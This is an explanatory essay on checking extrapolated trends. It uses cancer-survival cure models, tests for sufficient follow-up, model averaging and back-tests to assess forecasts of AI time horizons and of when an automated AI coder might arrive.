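Some limits deserve more confidence than others. Data centres and power lines take years to build, so an estimate of the electricity available next year is fairly firm, and a forecaster can reject a curve that would require many times that amount. Estimates of how hard month-long tasks are for AI rest mostly on judgement, so a forecaster should give less weight to a curve that conflicts with them but keep it in the forecast.

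NICE arranged a check of this kind for nivolumab. In 2017 it recommended the drug only through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising treatments in England while evidence accumulates. The company had to keep collecting survival data, which revealed the committee's mistake. Latimer and Adler note that NICE rarely reviews drugs outside the fund as thoroughly, so most extrapolations go unchecked.

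## Estimating a ceiling: cure fractions and plateaus

Limits on inputs rule out curves that rise too fast, but they don't show where a flattening curve will level off. Medical statisticians estimate such a level when a treatment cures some patients, because the survival curve then flattens above zero. They have redone some of these estimates after longer follow-up, which shows how far to trust a ceiling estimated early.

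The usual tool is the mixture cure model:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t)

Here c is the cure fraction, the share of patients who will never die of the disease, and S_u(t) is the survival curve of everyone else. Since S_u falls to zero, S levels off at c. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model estimates how many long-term survivors a group contains but does not identify them. Cured patients still die of other causes, so analysts who need lifetime estimates multiply c by the survival of the general population.

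Suppose a trial follows its patients for three years and two analysts fit cure models to the results. The first assumes that uncured patients die at a constant rate, so that their survival is S_u = exp(−0.6t), and estimates a cure fraction of 30 per cent. The second lets the death rate among the uncured fall over time, with S_u = exp(−0.42 × t^0.85), and estimates 10 per cent. Only the last row of the table includes deaths from other causes, and it assumes that cured patients live another 25 years on average.

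| Years since treatment | Alive if c = 30% | Alive if c = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 69% |
| 2 | 51% | 52% |
| 3 | 42% | 41% |
| 5 | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 30% | 15% |
| Average survival | 8.7 years | 5.2 years |

The curves stay within about 1.5 percentage points of each other during the trial. With 200 patients, the standard error of the two-year figure is 3.5 points, so the trial was too small to distinguish them. Cured patients account for 7.5 of the 8.7 years in the first estimate, although the trial followed nobody beyond year three.

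### When follow-up is long enough

If analysts knew the whole survival curve exactly, and had chosen one of the standard families for S_u, only one value of c would match it. In a real trial, c is identifiable only if follow-up continues until nearly all the uncured have died. Until then, the data look the same for a cured patient and an uncured patient who has not died yet. In the example, 17 per cent of the uncured are still alive at three years on the first curve and 34 per cent on the second.

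Doctors often call a patient cured after a fixed period, such as five years. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn that this convention doesn't satisfy the statistical condition, which depends on how fast the uncured die in each dataset. They describe a check by the statisticians Selukar and Othus, which accepts a cure model only if it has a better AIC than ordinary survival curves, if the estimated cure fraction is above 2.5 per cent, and if this ratio is below 5 per cent:

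r = S_u(end of follow-up) / S(end of follow-up)

Both curves in the example fail, with ratios of 40 and 84 per cent. A leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analysed passes easily, with a ratio of 0.6 per cent. It followed 261 patients for up to 7.3 years and counted a death, a relapse or a failure to reach remission as an event. The best cure model estimated a cure fraction of 32 per cent (95 per cent interval 27 to 38). Its AIC was 21 points better than that of the best ordinary curve, but three of the four cure models were within 2 points of one another.

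### The Maller and Zhou tests

In the 1990s the statisticians Maller and Zhou devised two tests for deciding whether to use a cure model. The first tests whether the survival curve is too high at the end of follow-up for all patients to be uncured. The second tests whether follow-up was long enough, using the gap between the last recorded death and the end of the trial. If uncured patients were still dying when the trial stopped, the last death should fall close to the end, so a long gap suggests that the uncured patients had already died.

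To judge the gap, the analyst counts the deaths, N, in a period of equal length just before the last death. With n patients in total, the test statistic is

α = (1 − N/n)^n

An α below 0.05 means that follow-up was sufficient. In the leukaemia trial, the last event came at 4.6 years, leaving a gap of 2.7 years. There were 19 events in the 2.7 years up to that event, so α is about three in a billion.

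The test is too easy to pass because α is close to e^(−N), so three deaths in the period are enough, whatever the size of the trial. Maller and Zhou recognised this and proposed a stricter version, which needs ten deaths. Simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) showed that the revised test also wrongly indicated sufficient follow-up more often than it should, especially as follow-up grew longer.

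The result can also reverse when more data arrive. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) cites Klebanov and Yakovlev's criticism that the test doesn't move steadily in one direction as follow-up lengthens. If a single patient in the leukaemia trial had relapsed after 7.2 years, the gap would have shrunk to a month. That relapse would be the only event in the period before the gap, α would be 0.37, and the test would no longer find the follow-up sufficient.

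How a hospital collects its data matters too. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined a study of 48 bone marrow transplant patients, in which staff actively monitored the patients for one year and then relied on routine reports. Using all 1.6 years of data, they saw little evidence for a cure fraction. When they used only the first year, both the plot and the tests supported a cure model.

Judging the plateau by eye is no safer. Yuen and Musta write that visual inspection is often ambiguous and leads analysts to overestimate the cure fraction. The tail may also be flat only because few patients were left to follow. Neither a plot nor a test can detect a second wave of deaths that starts after the data end.

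### How cure fractions moved with longer follow-up

The CheckMate 067 trial gave 945 patients with advanced melanoma ipilimumab, nivolumab or both. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* (Green, Kurt and colleagues, 2025) reports the cure fractions from an earlier analysis that tried several curves for the uncured patients. Even with five years of follow-up, the estimated cure fractions depended on which curve was used.

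| Treatment | Cure fraction, overall survival | Cure fraction, survival without progression |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 16–26% | 9–13% |
| Nivolumab | 38–46% | 29–33% |
| Both | 49–54% | 38–40% |

The ranges for survival without progression are at most about half as wide, because those events happen sooner. On ipilimumab, half the patients had died or got worse within 3 months, and half had died within 20 months. Five years of follow-up is therefore about twenty times the median for survival without progression and three times the median for overall survival.

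Green and colleagues then cut the data back to 12 and 30 months and refitted the models. Log-normal cure models overestimated the cure fraction at these early cuts. To steady the estimates, Green and colleagues assumed similar cure fractions for progression and overall survival, which let them use the more mature progression data to help estimate the fraction for overall survival. In simulations with a true cure fraction of 20 per cent, this assumption helped when they already knew the survival curve of the uncured fairly well. When they had only weak information about both the curve and the fraction, the estimates were 11 to 21 percentage points too high with or without the assumption. The weak prior for the fraction was centred on 50 per cent, and the data were too limited to correct it.

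Errors also occur in the other direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues summarise work by Othus and others, who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at two follow-up times each. The early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction was unpredictable. A forecaster therefore can't correct an early cure model by always lowering its estimate. *Predicting analysis times in randomized clinical trials with cancer immunotherapy* adds that early survival curves are unstable, so analysts may choose a different cure model at each analysis.

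Cure models beat standard curves when follow-up is long and there is a medical reason to expect cures, as in the ipilimumab trial that Bullement and colleagues studied. *Health Technology Reassessment* reports that in another melanoma trial, KEYNOTE-006, heavy censoring in the second half of the interim survival curves made extrapolations almost impossible to check. Long-term follow-up then showed a plateau for both pembrolizumab and ipilimumab, and the reassessment suggests that a cure model may suit these data better than the standard curves it used.

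### The ceiling of a logistic curve

The ceiling K of a logistic curve has the same role as the cure fraction c. Both describe a part of the curve that nobody has observed yet, so early estimates of either depend mostly on the assumed shape.

The ceiling K is harder to bound than a cure fraction. Survival can only fall, so before anyone fits a curve, the cure fraction c must lie between zero and the share of patients still alive, which is 42 per cent in the example. The longest time horizon measured so far gives a minimum for K, but the data give no maximum, so an early estimate of K can be too low by any factor.

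The early growth of an epidemic reveals little about when it will peak. Suppose two outbreaks grow at the same early rate, one among a million susceptible people and the other among ten million. Their early case counts are nearly identical, but the larger outbreak peaks about 3.3 doubling times later. Likewise, raising the ceiling of a logistic curve tenfold delays its inflection by about 3.3 doubling times and barely changes the start.

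Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested this on Spain's first wave of COVID-19. When they fitted an epidemic model to data from before the peak, it gave only a 26 per cent probability of a peak. Spain tightened confinement rules on 30 March, which may have helped, and the epidemic peaked around 18 April. Even after the peak, the date when confirmed cases would drop below 1,000 remained uncertain by around three months, and the actual figures departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

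Epidemiologists know why an epidemic has to end and roughly how many people it can infect, but forecasters of time horizons have no comparable figure.

### A plateau forecast for time horizons

Ge and colleagues nevertheless fitted a logistic curve to METR's data. They chose the ceiling, steepness and midpoint that minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. On the same 15 models they had used for the fit, the mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

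The choice of scale largely explains the result, as it did for the hyperbolic fits on LessWrong. Measuring errors in minutes makes the fit depend almost entirely on the models released since late 2024. Their horizons rise in roughly a straight line when plotted in minutes, which resembles the middle of an S-curve, but on a logarithmic scale they continue METR's straight line.

METR's exponential also has one parameter fewer, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

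Their second model separates two sources of capability:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each a logistic function of the release date, and reasoning is zero for models not trained to reason. Ge and colleagues fitted the six parameters, along with a slope for each model's success curve, to the record of passed and failed tasks. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

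This model has a mean squared error of 204, worse than the simple logistic curve. When Ge and colleagues replaced its two logistic functions with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. That is eight times the error of METR's exponential, even though this version includes METR's curve as a special case, since γ₂ can be close to zero. The error is larger because they fitted the model to task results but scored it in minutes, so the error in minutes is poor evidence about which form is right.

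The split does support an argument that a single logistic curve can't. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies each follow a logistic curve and their contributions multiply, the product grows exponentially until the first technology passes its inflection point, slows as each of the others passes its own, and levels off after the last. They read METR's extrapolation as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain exponential growth.

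### Testing the plateau

METR had rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing and because small changes in the data move the ceiling so much. Three measurements are enough to show the second problem. Suppose three AI systems, released at equal intervals, have horizons of 1 hour, 2 hours and y hours. The logistic curve through all three has the ceiling

K = 4 / (4 − y)

| Third horizon | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
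|---|---|
| 3.0 hours | 4 hours |
| 3.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours |
| 4.0 hours or more | None |

Raising the third measurement from 3.0 to 3.9 hours, a change well within METR's usual error bars, multiplies the estimated ceiling by ten. More data points reduce this sensitivity, but most points far below the ceiling add little.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the date of the inflection gives a rough value for the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes close to both is at about 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection on 6 June 2025, which puts the ceiling at about 3.4 hours. GPT-5 had reached only two thirds of that, so the data contained no plateau, and a medical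 analyst applying the 5 per cent check to a cure fraction would have stopped there.

The preprint by Ge and colleagues, dated 5 February 2026, uses data ending with a model released in November 2025. The table compares the ceiling with later measurements.

| METR published the estimate | AI system | Horizon (95% interval) | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–20) | 1.4 |
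| 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3–66) | 3.5 |
| 20 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | 12 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already public when the preprint appeared, but its interval included the ceiling. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 lies above the ceiling, so this plateau failed about two weeks after publication. METR has changed its tasks since then, but its January 2026 re-estimates changed its horizon estimates far too little to suggest that new tasks explain a twelvefold gap.

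The two-component model lasted a little longer before measurements contradicted it. It follows METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, when that trend reaches 6 or 7 hours. Reasoning would then be halfway to its ceiling, so the horizon could only roughly double again, to about 13 hours. The horizon measured in November was three times that.

METR's original exponential was also too low, though by less. Extended from GPT-5 at seven months per doubling, it gives about 10 hours in November 2026, a quarter of the measured figure. The later data therefore rule out two particular plateaus but don't confirm a constant growth rate. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts.

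Forecasters in other fields have made the same mistake. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, and energy forecasts that repeatedly showed growth in solar power stalling, while the real trends continued for years. Alexander argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives the trend or fall back on the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the rule's simplest form, a trend that is a years old has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more years. For a trend that began in 2019, this gives a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years.

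That figure depends on the starting date. If a forecaster counts from early 2024, when growth in time horizons appears to have sped up, the chance that the faster trend ends within two years is about 40 per cent. The rule gives a rough date for a change in the trend, which could be a further speed-up, but it doesn't estimate the level of a ceiling.

### Three different ceilings

People who argue about plateaus often mean different things by a ceiling. A benchmark has a ceiling when its hardest tasks are too easy for new AI systems. Percentage scores then flatten near 100 per cent. METR measures time horizons instead, and its tasks can't pin down the horizon of a system that passes almost all of them. METR notes that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. As systems came to pass most of those tasks, the curve didn't flatten, but the estimates became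 much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to this near-saturation. The longer tasks in METR's latest suite raised the limit, though Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

A technique has a ceiling when further investment in it brings little improvement. The base and reasoning components in Ge and colleagues' model have ceilings of this kind, and the fitted limits on reinforcement learning are also of this kind. Such ceilings can be real and still be poor guides to the limit on overall capability. In Alexander's example, the world airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each with its own limit. An engineer who fitted a logistic curve to propeller aircraft might have estimated their top speed correctly but badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

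A ceiling on AI capability itself would hold across techniques. To establish one, a forecaster would need to see several measures flatten together while they still had room at the top, even as computing power and research effort kept growing and developers kept trying new methods. A single benchmark could flatten because of its tasks, and many could flatten because one technique had stopped producing gains.

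Such a ceiling can be economic rather than a limit of physics or intelligence. The airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because, in Alexander's account, the last engine type reached its limit and no country had enough reason to pay for a better one. AI progress could stall in the same way if investors stopped paying for larger training runs. Spending would then level off before the time horizon did, and a forecaster could see the change in companies' budgets and chip orders without fitting a ceiling to the horizons.

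## Averaging over several curves

If several curves remain after the checks on fit, inputs and ceilings, a forecaster can combine them instead of choosing one. Model averaging gives each curve a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The combined probability that something happens by date t is

P(t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + …

Here P₁(t) is the probability according to the first curve and w₁ is that curve's weight. If a curve with a weight of 60 per cent gives an event a 90 per cent chance, and a curve with a weight of 40 per cent gives it a 20 per cent chance, the combined probability is 62 per cent.

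Forecasters should average probabilities rather than time horizons. Suppose one curve predicts a horizon of 1,000 hours for a certain month, and a superexponential curve has reached infinity by then. The average horizon is infinite even if the superexponential curve has a weight of only 1 per cent.

### Three ways to set the weights

Akaike weights come from the AIC scores. If Δ is the difference between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set, the weight is

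w = exp(−Δ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all curves)

Dividing by 2 puts the score back on the scale of a likelihood. If the AICs of two curves differ by 2, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the curves get weights of 73 and 27 per cent. That is weak evidence, but an analyst who picks the curve with the lowest AIC treats it as decisive. In Cao and colleagues' cancer trial, the Weibull curve's AIC was lower by half a point, which gives it a weight of 56 per cent.

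Bayesian model averaging weights each curve by the probability that it is the true one:

P(curve | data) ∝ P(curve) × p(data | curve)

P(curve) is the forecaster's prior probability for the curve. The other factor, the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data under the curve, averaged over the prior for the curve's parameters. A flexible curve spreads its probability over many possible records, so it usually gives less to the actual one. The result depends on the parameter priors. If the data determine a parameter precisely and its prior is uniform, making that prior ten times as wide divides the curve's odds by about ten, although the fitted curve hardly changes.

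Replacing AIC with BIC in the Akaike formula is a common shortcut that approximates the Bayesian weights when all curves start with equal probability. In Cao and colleagues' trial, this gives the exponential a weight of 71 per cent, whereas the AIC version favours a different curve.

Stacking looks for the mixture that best predicts data left out of the fit. The analyst fits every curve without observation yᵢ, records the probability that each fit gives to yᵢ, and chooses the weights that maximise

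Σ ln(w₁ × p₁(yᵢ) + w₂ × p₂(yᵢ) + …)

Suppose curve A gives a probability of 0.6 to each of three held-out results and 0.1 to a fourth, while curve B gives 0.3 to each of the three and 0.6 to the fourth. Multiplying the probabilities gives odds of 4 to 3 for A, or a weight of 57 per cent. Stacking gives A 65 per cent. With ten times as many results in the same pattern, multiplying gives A 95 per cent, while stacking still gives it 65. Stacking weights don't measure how likely each curve is to be true, so stacking suits a forecaster who suspects that none of them is.

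### Weights from the observed range

All three methods weight the curves using existing measurements, so two curves that fit equally well keep roughly their starting weights, however far apart their forecasts are. The earlier example of 11 systems on a logistic trend shows how slowly the weights change. The table gives the Akaike weight of the true curve when the only alternative is an exponential, ignoring chance variation.

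| Height of the logistic curve, as a share of its ceiling | Weight on the logistic curve |
|---|---|
| 9% | 27% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 67% | 65% |
| 80% | 88% |

The 27 per cent in the first row comes almost entirely from AIC's penalty for the extra parameter, so a forecaster would be wrong to present it as evidence from the data about a plateau.

The formula also treats noisy scores as exact. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's best and worst trends differ by 6 points in leave-one-out score. One point of this score corresponds to about two AIC points, so the formula would give odds of 400 to 1 in favour of the best trend. With the older AI systems included, the gap is 3 points and the odds would be 20 to 1. For the primate milk data, the formula would give the best model about 90 per cent of the weight, although Vehtari and Bockting saw no practical difference between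 the models.

Stacking on later data would test the forecasts more directly. For example, a forecaster could fit each curve to systems released before 2026 and weight the curves by how well they predicted the 2026 systems. But this test would use a handful of systems and cover only one year, while the forecast might cover five.

Averaging also can't make up for a missing curve shape, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the set. In the ipilimumab trial that Bullement and colleagues studied, all the curves that fitted reasonably well underestimated five-year survival, so any average of them would have been at least 4.9 percentage points too low.

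### Simulated trials of averaging

Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2021), in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging*, tested whether averaging beats choosing one curve. They reused the simulated cancer trials from their 2020 study, with its 12 scenarios and eight candidate curves, and tried several ways of combining the estimates of average survival:

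- weights from the BIC formula
- equal weights for curves whose AIC or BIC was within a fixed margin of the best, from 2 to 10 points
- equal weights for all eight curves

The best averaging method usually had a smaller mean squared error than the best method of choosing one curve, and never a larger one. But the share of estimates within 10 per cent of the true value rose in four scenarios, fell in four and barely changed in the other four. All four increases came from the two trials with the least mature data. In one of these, a trial of the leukaemia drug venetoclax, only 15 of 194 patients had died. Averaging did not reduce bias in any scenario and noticeably increased it in two.

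The gains were larger after a plausibility check removed any curve whose estimate was more than 25 per cent from the true value. Weighting the remaining curves equally then gave the lowest mean squared error in 9 of the 12 scenarios. When the true curve for pertuzumab was a generalised gamma, 34 per cent of estimates from the best single-curve method were within 10 per cent of the truth, and averaging raised this to 69 per cent. For pembrolizumab, also with a generalised gamma as the true curve, the share rose only from 39 to 45 per cent. When the true pertuzumab curve was exponential, averaging did slightly worse than the best single-curve method (91 against 93 per cent), because BIC was already choosing the right form.

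Giving equal weights to all curves within a wide margin worked better than BIC weights in eight or nine scenarios, depending on the margin. Gallacher and colleagues had expected this weakness in BIC weights. When two curves differ by 5 in BIC, the better-fitting one gets 92.4 per cent of the weight. The average is then almost the same as that curve alone, which may extrapolate badly even though it fits better.

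Analysts can't copy the plausibility check in practice, because it used the true answer. A check centred on the truth keeps curves that err in both directions, and their errors partly cancel in the average. Gallacher and colleagues repeated the test with the check centred 10 per cent too high or too low. Averaging still matched or beat the best single-curve method whenever the true curve was a Weibull or generalised gamma, but it did worse when the true curve was exponential. Experts can be wrong by much more than 10 per cent, as they were about immunotherapy. The true curve was also always one of the eight candidates, so the study doesn't show how averaging performs when the right shape is missing.

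Like the immature trials, the record of AI time horizons has few observations and a growth rate that may be changing, so equal weights for the plausible curves are a reasonable starting point. They are also easier to explain than a formula whose output changes from 400:1 to 20:1 when older systems are added.

### Averaging checked against longer follow-up

Negrín, Nam and Briggs (2017), in *Bayesian Solutions for Handling Uncertainty in Survival Extrapolation*, fitted a wide range of curves to eight years of registry data on two artificial hips, the Charnley and the Spectron, and compared the curves' average with later data. To allow for a curve's parameters changing after the eight years, they included an optimistic and a sceptical version in the average. With the best-fitting curve, the Spectron had a 100 per cent probability of being cost-effective at a threshold of £20,000. Averaging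 lowered this to 93 per cent, which would have led to the same decision. With 16 years of follow-up, the probability was zero.

Another approach changes the weights over time. Che, Green and Baio (2022), in *Blended Survival Curves*, mix a flexible curve, which follows the trial data closely, with a second curve that expresses outside assumptions about long-term survival. One formula for such a blend is

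S(t) = S_trial(t)^(1 − π(t)) × S_long(t)^π(t)

The weight π(t) is zero during the trial and rises to 1 at a date the analyst chooses. If the trial curve gives 40 per cent alive at five years, the long-term curve gives 10 per cent and π is one half, the blend gives 20 per cent. Blending lets analysts use an expert's view for the long term without worsening the fit to the trial data. But the trial data don't determine how fast π should rise, so analysts need to show results for several choices.

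An AI forecaster could blend curves in the same way, using the measured doubling time for the next year and, for the 2030s, a growth rate based on spending plans. That avoids judging the long-term assumption by how well it fits the past, which is weak evidence of whether it will hold.

### A mixture for the one-month horizon

Mixing Moss's four trends combines different forecasts of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. The average date is September 2028 for the linear trend, November 2027 for the quadratic and January 2028 for the power law, while the saturating trend almost never reaches one month. Moss's data end in December 2025, so these dates illustrate the method and are not a current forecast.

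The table's probabilities come from placing each date at the middle of a bell curve whose two sides match Moss's 95 per cent interval. The table assumes that the saturating trend never crosses, and it gives each trend a weight of 25 per cent.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Under 1% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadratic | 61% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
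| Power law | 45% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Saturating | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture | 26% | 69% | 75% | 75% |

Unless the forecaster changes the weights, the mixture's probability stops rising at about 75 per cent, because the remaining quarter of the weight is on a trend that never reaches one month.

The average date is undefined because a quarter of the mixture has no date to average. Averaging the three dates that exist gives March 2028, but this implicitly sets the saturating trend's weight to zero. The median is still defined, because more than half of the weight is on trends that cross the threshold. It is July 2028, four months later than the average of the three dates.

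The result of weighting curves equally depends on how the forecaster lists them. The quadratic and the power law both accelerate, and the dates they predict are only two months apart, but listing them separately gives acceleration half of the weight. Giving a third each to steady growth, acceleration and saturation instead lowers the probability by the end of 2027 from 26 to 18 per cent.

New measurements can shift the weights when the curves assign them different probabilities. If the next result is five times as probable under each of the three rising trends as under the saturating one, the saturating trend's weight falls from 25 per cent to 6, and the limit on the final probability rises to 94 per cent.

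### The AI Futures Project's mixture

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used a mixture to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. It ran its model separately with coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons, then combined the three forecasts using weights that each author chose.

Uplift got the most weight, partly because its target is the clearest of the three. Uplift minus 1 is also expected to stay closer to an exponential as effective compute grows. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) supports giving time horizons less weight, arguing that they are probably too poorly defined to show how much their doubling times shorten.

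These weights are based on how well the authors understand each measure rather than how well its curve fits past data. This is sensible because AIC can't compare curves fitted to different quantities.

Kokotajlo's three forecasts gave almost the same date. He called them independent and took their agreement as some reason to be more confident. He had chosen the parameters without working out the results in his head, so he hadn't simply tuned them to make the forecasts agree.

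But the forecasts share most of their calculations. Each measure only determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the same simulation then calculates when developers will have that much. If the simulated growth is too slow, all three dates are too late. Every version also uses the same estimate of current coding uplift. The Epoch index is used in both the revenue curve and the correction to the growth rate of uplift. Halstead, one of the three authors, noted that the model's input data were rough and hadn't been updated since December 2025.

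The authors' guesses are another shared source of error. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift, its doubling time and the levels of uplift, revenue and time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Someone who expects an Automated Coder soon may set low targets for all three. The group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

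Suppose three methods each give a date with a standard error of 1.5 years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard error of 0.9 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard error of 1.4 years, hardly better than a single method. The three dates would then typically scatter by only about eight months around their common value, so they would normally agree closely even when all three were wrong.

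Lifland and colleagues' final forecasts, which they adjusted by hand, differed far more from one another than the dates from Kokotajlo's three methods did. All of these dates are for the Automated Coder and assume that only technical limits slow development.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
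| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors used the same model, but their medians span more than two years. That is a larger difference than Kokotajlo got by changing the measure, which suggests that much of the result depends on personal judgement.

Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, based on the group's estimate that real progress was running at about 75 per cent of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. That speed would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and 60 per cent would put it in early 2028. This method doesn't use the simulation, so it is more independent than the other three. But Kokotajlo helped to write the scenario, and the speed estimate partly relies on the group's own uplift figures.

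In November, new evidence conflicted with the shared model. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to one that large. The group could not establish why the model was wrong. An error in the simulated pace of research would affect the forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons, so agreement between them could not have revealed it.

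The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. This is a form of Bayesian averaging in which each simulation gets a weight of one or zero. The median date for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers became February 2027. The forecast moved later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Because so few of the original simulations had predicted the November figure, the result depends heavily on assumptions at the model's extremes, which the group had the least reason to check.

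The group published simpler extrapolations alongside this one, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, so they are not fully independent. A model built by other people on different data would be a stronger check. METR's simpler model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33, predicted in February that near-complete automation of AI research would arrive around 2032. That date is noticeably later, though it is for a different milestone.

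### Reporting an average

An averaged date alone doesn't show whether the curves agree. In the one-month example, July 2028 could come from four curves that all reach the threshold in 2028, or from three that reach it and one that never does. Printing each curve's forecast beside the average shows which case applies.

The forecaster should also report the weights, say where they came from, and repeat the calculation with different weights. The next table does this for Moss's trends.

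| Weights | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | Eventually | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on each trend | 26% | 69% | 75% | July 2028 |
| A third each on steady growth, acceleration and saturation | 18% | 60% | 67% | October 2028 |
| 5% on saturation, the rest shared equally | 34% | 88% | 95% | April 2028 |
| 50% on saturation, the rest shared equally | 18% | 46% | 50% | None |

Across the first three rows, the median varies by only six months, but the chance that AI never reaches the threshold on these trends ranges from 5 to 33 per cent. Someone planning for 2028 could use any of the three, but someone deciding whether a month-long horizon will ever arrive would first need to choose how much weight to give saturation, which Moss's data can't determine.

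Forecasters can also reserve some weight for curves they haven't thought of. The AI Futures Model gave Halstead a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80, which is about the same as giving one eighth of the weight to an unnamed curve that doesn't reach an Automated Coder by 2035. Lifland also moves his dates later to allow for unknown errors. The *AI 2027* model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he used 2030, and in August he thought the later date looked more accurate. He then moved his forecasts earlier because of METR's findings in November, so a reserve for unknown curves should cover faster progress as well as slower.

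## Checking extrapolations against later data

Weights that forecasters choose by judgement remain untested until someone compares the forecasts with later measurements. A back-test makes this comparison using existing data. The analyst picks a past date, called the origin, and fits each candidate curve only to data measured up to then. The analyst then extends the curves beyond the origin, scores their errors against the later measurements, moves the origin and repeats.

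A convenient score for time-horizon forecasts is the error in doublings, log₂(forecast / measured). A forecast of 20 hours when the measured horizon is 40 hours has an error of −1. A back-test should use the figures that were available on its start date. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, so a back-test that starts in autumn 2025 should use the older, lower estimate.

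The next table shows a back-test of the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026. One set of forecasts starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and the other from Claude Opus 4.6. Both sets are for November 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours.

| Doubling time | From November 2025 (4.8 hours) | Error in doublings | From February 2026 (12 hours) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
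| 196 days | 17 hours | −1.2 | 32 hours | −0.3 |
| 131 days | 33 hours | −0.3 | 51 hours | +0.3 |
| 89 days | 82 hours | +1.0 | 101 hours | +1.3 |

From November 2025, the 131-day rate is clearly the best. From February 2026, it ties with the long-run rate of 196 days, because Opus 4.6's estimate was well above the trend and so the slower rate started from a high point. Both tests also end at the same measurement, and METR's usual error bars are a factor of two in each direction. The table therefore provides mild evidence against the 89-day rate and little evidence about the other two.

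### Why one history gives few tests

The period held out for testing should be as long as the real forecast. Curves that differ by a few months over three doublings can differ by years over seventeen doublings, so a curve that does best in a one-year test may still be a poor choice for 2030.

Longer test periods allow fewer separate tests. METR's data cover nearly eight years. If a forecaster needs at least three years of data for the first fit, the remaining data allow four separate one-year tests but only one four-year test, and four years is the length of a forecast from late 2026 to 2030. Moving the forecast's start date a month at a time produces more four-year tests, but neighbouring ones share 47 of their 48 months. They would all include the arrival of reasoning models, so a curve that happened to fit that period well would have an advantage in all of them.

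Medical analysts have more histories to test on than AI forecasters do, because each clinical trial provides a separate one. Many trials also have several published data cuts, so an analyst can fit curves to an early cut and compare them with a later one.

### Survival curves across data cuts

Bullement and colleagues ran such a test on the trial of avelumab in a rare skin cancer. They had four data cuts for its 88 patients, taken when every patient still alive had been followed for at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. At the last cut, 32.1 per cent of patients were alive at 36 months. The table compares a log-normal curve with a spline.

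| Data cut | AIC, log-normal | AIC, spline | Error in 36-month survival, log-normal | Error in 36-month survival, spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 377.7 | 379.3 | −10.2 points | −6.6 points |
| 18 months | 431.5 | 432.3 | −8.7 points | −5.1 points |
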